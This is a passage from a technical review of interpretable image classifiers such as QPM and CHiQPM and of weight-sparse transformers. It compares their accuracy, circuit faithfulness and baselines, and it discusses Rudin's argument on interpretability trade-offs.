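Some QPM features respond to both birds and cars, which shows that the problem can arise without an attack. A reader who saw only the bird photographs for one of these features might find a convincing name for it and never learn that it also responds to cars. MonoQPM at least reveals the other group.

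### Testing the explanations on people

Norrenbrock and colleagues wrote in *Q-SENN* that measuring interpretability for people requires experiments with human subjects. MonoQPM's evaluation instead uses prediction sets, attribute labels, the known difference between birds and cars, and DINOv3. Wong and colleagues did ask workers to predict a model's choices, but their study is only indirect evidence for quantised layers, because it used a frozen backbone and decision-layer weights that could take any value.

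*MonoQPM* argues that people can't easily judge a split by looking at it, because they don't know which concepts the network uses. This is a good reason not to ask people whether a group of photographs looks coherent, but researchers could still ask them to predict what the network will do. An experiment could show one group of people QPM's whole features and another group MonoQPM's concepts, and ask both which of two similar species the network will choose for a new photograph. If the second group predicted more accurately, the concepts would be useful to people even if nobody could name them perfectly.

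### Making the whole network sparse

Another way to answer the objection is to make the computation behind the features readable too. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* does this for small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, the researchers keep only the largest weights in every part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually keep fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models.

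They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task they removed as many units as possible while keeping performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models of similar ability. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

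Another circuit measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a longer list would dilute the signal and cause errors. The complete model did fail on longer lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than a plausible label is. However, some of the units in these circuits still had more than one meaning when the researchers looked beyond the chosen task.

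In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) questions how faithful such circuits are. He mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same kind of pruning also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It did so with over 95 per cent accuracy, although a sensible version of the task needed only about 10 nodes.

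Drori also tested sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both had the same gender, whereas the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent. These circuits evidently used a shortcut that the full model did not rely on.

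Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. He also replaced removed units with zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. QPM's last step avoids this problem because the sum contains only five features and can be read without pruning.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examines single weights without choosing a task first. The researchers set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. This should recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else should recover no more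 than 25 per cent.

The table shows how many non-zero weights had a rule that held up reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule (%) |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code | 15.0 |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6 |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4 |

The two models trained on stories have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison. Sparsity made reliable rules about six times as common, but roughly nine in ten of the remaining weights still had none. The true share of weights with a reliable rule may be higher, because the rules can describe only nearby words and not, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

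One neuron in the code model appeared simply to detect numbers, but its nine input weights had separate rules, including ones for numbers with one, two or three digits. A name that fits a whole neuron can therefore hide several distinct roles, much as one QPM feature can hide several concepts.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that TopK sparsity made neurons clearer. A language model described what activated each neuron, then used the description to predict which new examples would activate it. Its predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This was 43 per cent better than the result for a dense model with the same loss, which implies about 61 per cent accuracy for the dense model.

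The main obstacle is scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that weight-sparse training needs much more computing power than ordinary training, and that the models become hard to interpret beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. That limit rules out large language models, but ResNet-50's backbone has only a little over 20 million weights before any are removed, so a sparse backbone for a model like QPM seems feasible at that size. It is less certain that its circuits would be readable, because these measurements come from models of text and code, and recognising a crest in any pose may take a much larger circuit than closing a quotation mark.

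## What the cases show about the cost in accuracy

A decision layer with five equally weighted features per class can be almost as accurate as a dense layer on the same backbone. With ResNet-50, CHiQPM's accuracy is 1.3 percentage points below the dense network's on the birds, 0.2 on the cars and 0.8 on ImageNet. These gaps are small partly because of the baseline, and they do not include the accuracy lost by making the features meaningful.

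### The models under one protocol

In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock and colleagues compared the models on the same photographs, using backbones pretrained only on ImageNet. ProtoPool is a 2022 prototype network whose classes share a pool of about 200 prototypes. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns refer to the birds.

| Model (ResNet-50) | CUB-2011 | Stanford Cars | ImageNet | Features in total | Features per class |
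|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Sparse layer without fine-tuning | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 | 809 | 5 |
| PIP-Net | 82.0 | 86.5 | – | 731 | 12 |
| ProtoPool | 79.4 | 87.5 | – | 202 | 202 |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 | 50 | 5 |
| Q-SENN | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 | 50 | 5 |
| QPM | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 | 50 | 5 |
| CHiQPM | 85.3 | 91.9 | 75.3 | 50 | 5 |

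According to the paper's abstract, CHiQPM keeps 99 per cent of the accuracy of uninterpretable models. The difference is larger when measured in mistakes. CHiQPM misclassifies 14.7 per cent of the bird photographs and the dense network 13.4 per cent, so CHiQPM makes roughly a tenth more mistakes. On the cars and ImageNet, it makes about 3 per cent more mistakes.

The order of the last four models is less certain than it looks in the table. A difference of 0.2 points on the birds amounts to about 12 of the 5,774 test photographs, and each model's accuracy varies by 0.2 or 0.3 points between training runs. When the researchers retrained Q-SENN for the same paper, it reached 91.8 per cent on the cars, the same as QPM, instead of 91.5. With the small Swin transformer, the SLDD-Model was slightly more accurate than QPM on both birds and cars. CHiQPM does well with all four backbones they tried,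 but the accuracy gap between it and the dense network ranges from 1.1 to 2.0 points on the birds and from zero to 1.6 on the cars.

CHiQPM's lead of 1.1 points over QPM on ImageNet is too large to be noise, but CHiQPM was also fine-tuned for longer, with 70 passes through the images compared with QPM's 40. Q-SENN also had 70 passes and reached only 74.3 per cent, so longer training is unlikely to explain the whole lead, though it could explain part of it. The dense network is the standard download with no further training, and it might also have improved with more.

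### Why the papers report different numbers

The same model has different accuracies in different papers, mainly because the images differ in size and cropping. The SLDD-Model and Q-SENN papers used images of 448 by 448 pixels. *QPM* instead cropped each image to the bird and shrank it to 224 by 224, as is usual in prototype research. It also tested the models at that size without the crop. The table shows the results on the bird images, in per cent.

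| Photographs | Dense | SLDD-Model | Q-SENN | QPM | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 pixels, not cropped to the bird | 86.7 | 85.7 | 85.9 | – | – |
| 224 pixels, cropped to the bird | 86.6 | 84.5 | 84.7 | 85.1 | 82.0 |
| 224 pixels, not cropped to the bird | 84.2 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 74.9 |

The SLDD-Model is 1.0 point less accurate than the dense network on large images and about 2 points less accurate on small ones. This may be because a feature that responds to an eye or a wing bar needs enough pixels, although nobody has tested this explanation. Cropping matters most for PIP-Net, which loses 7.1 points without it. The crop relies on human annotations of where the bird is, so the uncropped results are closer to what a user would get.

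ProtoPool's position depends on more than the pictures. *Q-SENN* lists it at 85.5 per cent on the birds and 88.9 on the cars, compared with 79.4 and 87.5 in the common table. The higher bird figure would put it ahead of CHiQPM. ProtoPool's designers started from a backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, which helps in recognising birds. However, the Hannover group could not reproduce the published results even with that pretraining. The lower figure is therefore fairer for comparing methods, but it may understate what ProtoPool can do.

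### What each constraint costs

The rows of the common table differ in several ways at once. The experiments in *Take 5* separate these differences better because Norrenbrock and colleagues added the constraints one at a time. The next table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The middle columns compare a sparse layer that may use any feature with the dense network, and the last column gives the additional loss when the fine-tuned model has only 50 features.

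| Dataset | Classes | Five weights per class, backbone frozen | Five weights per class, fine-tuned | Further loss with 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| CUB-2011 | 200 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| NABirds | 555 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 13.9 | −0.6 | 3.9 |

Using five weights per class lowers accuracy substantially only while the backbone is frozen. After fine-tuning, the loss is at most 0.4 points, and accuracy on ImageNet rises slightly, though the sparse network again had extra training that the dense one did not. Limiting the network to 50 features lowers accuracy more, and the loss tends to grow with the number of classes. This makes sense because each feature is shared by 10 types of aircraft but 100 ImageNet classes.

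The frozen layer in the common table loses 8.6 points on the birds, compared with 2.6. The results in *Take 5* account for the difference. A layer taken directly from the elastic net, with no more than five weights per class, reached 78.0 per cent. Starting from a less sparse layer and deleting its smallest weights gave 81.8 per cent, probably because a weaker penalty shrinks the useful weights less. Training the dense network with the diversity loss, which reduces overlap between features, raised this to 84.0 per cent and left a loss of 2.6 points. Most of the 8.6-point loss therefore comes from how the layer was fitted and from overlapping features.

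Restricting the weights to a few values does not measurably reduce accuracy on these datasets. Rounding did not lower Q-SENN's accuracy on the birds or on the cars, where it scored 92.9 per cent with rounding and 92.6 without. With ResNet-50, QPM, which uses binary weights, was also more accurate than the SLDD-Model, which uses unrestricted ones, on all three datasets in the common table. QPM chooses its features differently, so the gain does not come from binary weights alone, but they evidently leave the backbone enough freedom to adapt.

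Longer explanations improve accuracy modestly. With ten features per class, QPM reached 85.7 per cent on the birds, 92.1 on the cars and 74.5 on ImageNet. These scores are 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than with five features, and the score on the cars matches the dense network's. A developer who thinks people can follow ten features as easily as five could gain this accuracy with almost no drawback.

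### Where accuracy falls steeply

Accuracy falls unevenly as a model becomes more compact. In the SLDD-Model, it hardly changes until a class has fewer than five features. When Norrenbrock and colleagues reduced the total number of features instead, accuracy fell slowly down to a threshold and then steeply. The threshold differed between datasets, and they advise finding it by experiment. Five features per class and 50 in total therefore work on these datasets but may not suit others.

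Better optimisation makes the steep part of the accuracy drop less severe. QPM's advantage over the earlier models is largest at around 20 features in total, and CHiQPM's lead over QPM also widens as the models get smaller. Part of the drop is unavoidable. In one series of CHiQPM models, each class used a tenth of the total features. With 20 features, each class gets two, which allows only 190 combinations, so 200 species cannot all have different ones.

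The evidence is mixed on whether using more than 50 features improves accuracy. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that it improved QPM only negligibly. But when they gave Q-SENN 202 features on the birds, its accuracy rose 1.7 points to 86.4 per cent, and with 195 features on the cars it rose 0.7 points to 92.2 per cent. This made it about as accurate as the dense network, with five features per class. However, with more features than bird species, each species could have its own class detector. Gaining the last point or two of accuracy may therefore mean losing the property that made the explanations informative.

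### What accuracy trades against

People often say that readable models trade accuracy for fidelity, but the two cannot conflict in Q-SENN because Norrenbrock and colleagues measure fidelity by accuracy. If fidelity instead means faithfulness, there is still no trade-off at the last step, because the explanation of that step is exact whether the model is right 50 or 90 per cent of the time.

Accuracy can conflict with compactness, as the curves show, and with how meaningful the features are. The second conflict is harder to measure, but the CHiQPM experiments give some idea of it. The feature grounding loss makes the features match human attributes better, but Norrenbrock and colleagues set its weight to 3 because higher values reduced accuracy.

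Some apparent trade-offs between accuracy and alignment with human attributes are avoidable. QPM uses a normalisation that lets an absent feature affect the score. Removing it raised alignment from 1.9 to 3.2 but lowered accuracy on the birds from 84.8 to 83.9 per cent. CHiQPM keeps the normalisation but sets negative values to zero. Together with the grounding loss, this raised accuracy to 85.3 per cent and alignment to 3.8.

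The size of the trade-off also depends on the test data. On TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds are misleading, the sparse models are far more accurate than the dense one. On an ordinary test set, a dense network can gain accuracy from any cue that correlates with the class, including cues that would fail elsewhere, so part of the accuracy that a compact model loses may not be useful.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

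The best-known argument against a general trade-off is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models must be harder to interpret. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as a defendant's age and number of previous offences, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. In one of her examples, three short rules predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, the commercial risk-scoring software. A readable model also lets developers find and correct problems in the data, which can raise accuracy.

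The more general argument behind this is that many problems have a large number of almost equally accurate models, and the larger this set is, the more likely it is to include one that people can understand. The Hannover models fit this argument well. They select different features, connect them to the classes by different rules and use different kinds of weight, yet their accuracies on the birds are within 0.8 points of each other.

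In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) treat interpretability, however it is defined, as a restriction on the models a learner may choose from. Accuracy may suffer if none of the permitted models is about as good as the best model overall. With few training examples, a restriction can even improve accuracy by reducing overfitting. On this view, there is no general rule, and researchers have to measure the effect on accuracy for each problem and each restriction.

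A further objection is that the restriction covers only the last step. Pixels are not meaningful measurements, and a QPM can use a simple final sum only because millions of unrestricted weights first turn the pixels into suitable features. Its results are good evidence that a readable last step reduces accuracy only slightly, but much weaker evidence for Rudin's claim about whole models, since most of the computation remains a black box.

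Work from 2026 suggests that models lose more accuracy when the restriction applies to more than the decision layer. M-CBM, whose features have to match a written description, lost between 3.0 and 6.6 points with about five concepts per decision. Its frozen backbone probably accounts for some of this, but the largest loss was on skin lesions, the kind of medical task for which Rudin most wants interpretable models. The main drawback of language models that are sparse throughout is that they need more computing power, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports, so they are less capable on a fixed budget.

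Rudin claims only that a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy isn't necessary, so these cases don't refute her. DINO-QPM supports her claim because it matches the accuracy of a linear probe on the same frozen backbone, although that accuracy again depends on an opaque part of the model, the adapter.

### What the baseline leaves out

All these gaps are between a readable model and a dense one with the same backbone. That is the right comparison for measuring the effect of the decision layer, but a user who wants the most accurate classifier has better options than a dense ResNet-50, which dates from 2015.

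Even for ResNet-50, the ImageNet baseline is not the strongest available. The group used PyTorch's older V1 weights, which reach 76.1 per cent accuracy, instead of the newer V2 weights, which reach about 80.9. They avoided V2 because its class detectors lower its class-independence, to 92.6 per cent in *QPM* compared with 99.4 for V1. This was sensible, but it means that the need for shared features ruled out the more accurate starting point. CHiQPM's accuracy gap on ImageNet is about 5.6 points when measured against V2, compared with 0.8 against V1.

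The best classifiers were already further ahead in 2022. *CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a large model trained on images and text, reached 91.0 per cent on ImageNet, almost 16 points more than CHiQPM. *A Novel Plug-in Module for Fine-Grained Visual Classification* (Chou, Lin and Kao, 2022) reached 92.8 per cent on the birds, 7.5 points more than CHiQPM. CoCa has about 2 billion weights, and both systems learned from far more data than the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, so these differences are poor evidence of how much accuracy a readable layer loses. They still matter to a hospital or a carmaker deciding whether to use CHiQPM, because the accuracy it would give up depends on which classifier it would otherwise use.

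Better features may close much of this gap without making the decision layer less readable. CoCa reached 90.6 per cent with its image encoder frozen and only the classification head trained, so good features need little adjustment for a new task, at least when the head can combine them without restriction. DINO-QPM shows that a binary layer can benefit too. On uncropped bird photographs, it scores 5.4 points higher than QPM, which is about four times the gap between QPM and the more accurate dense ResNet-50.
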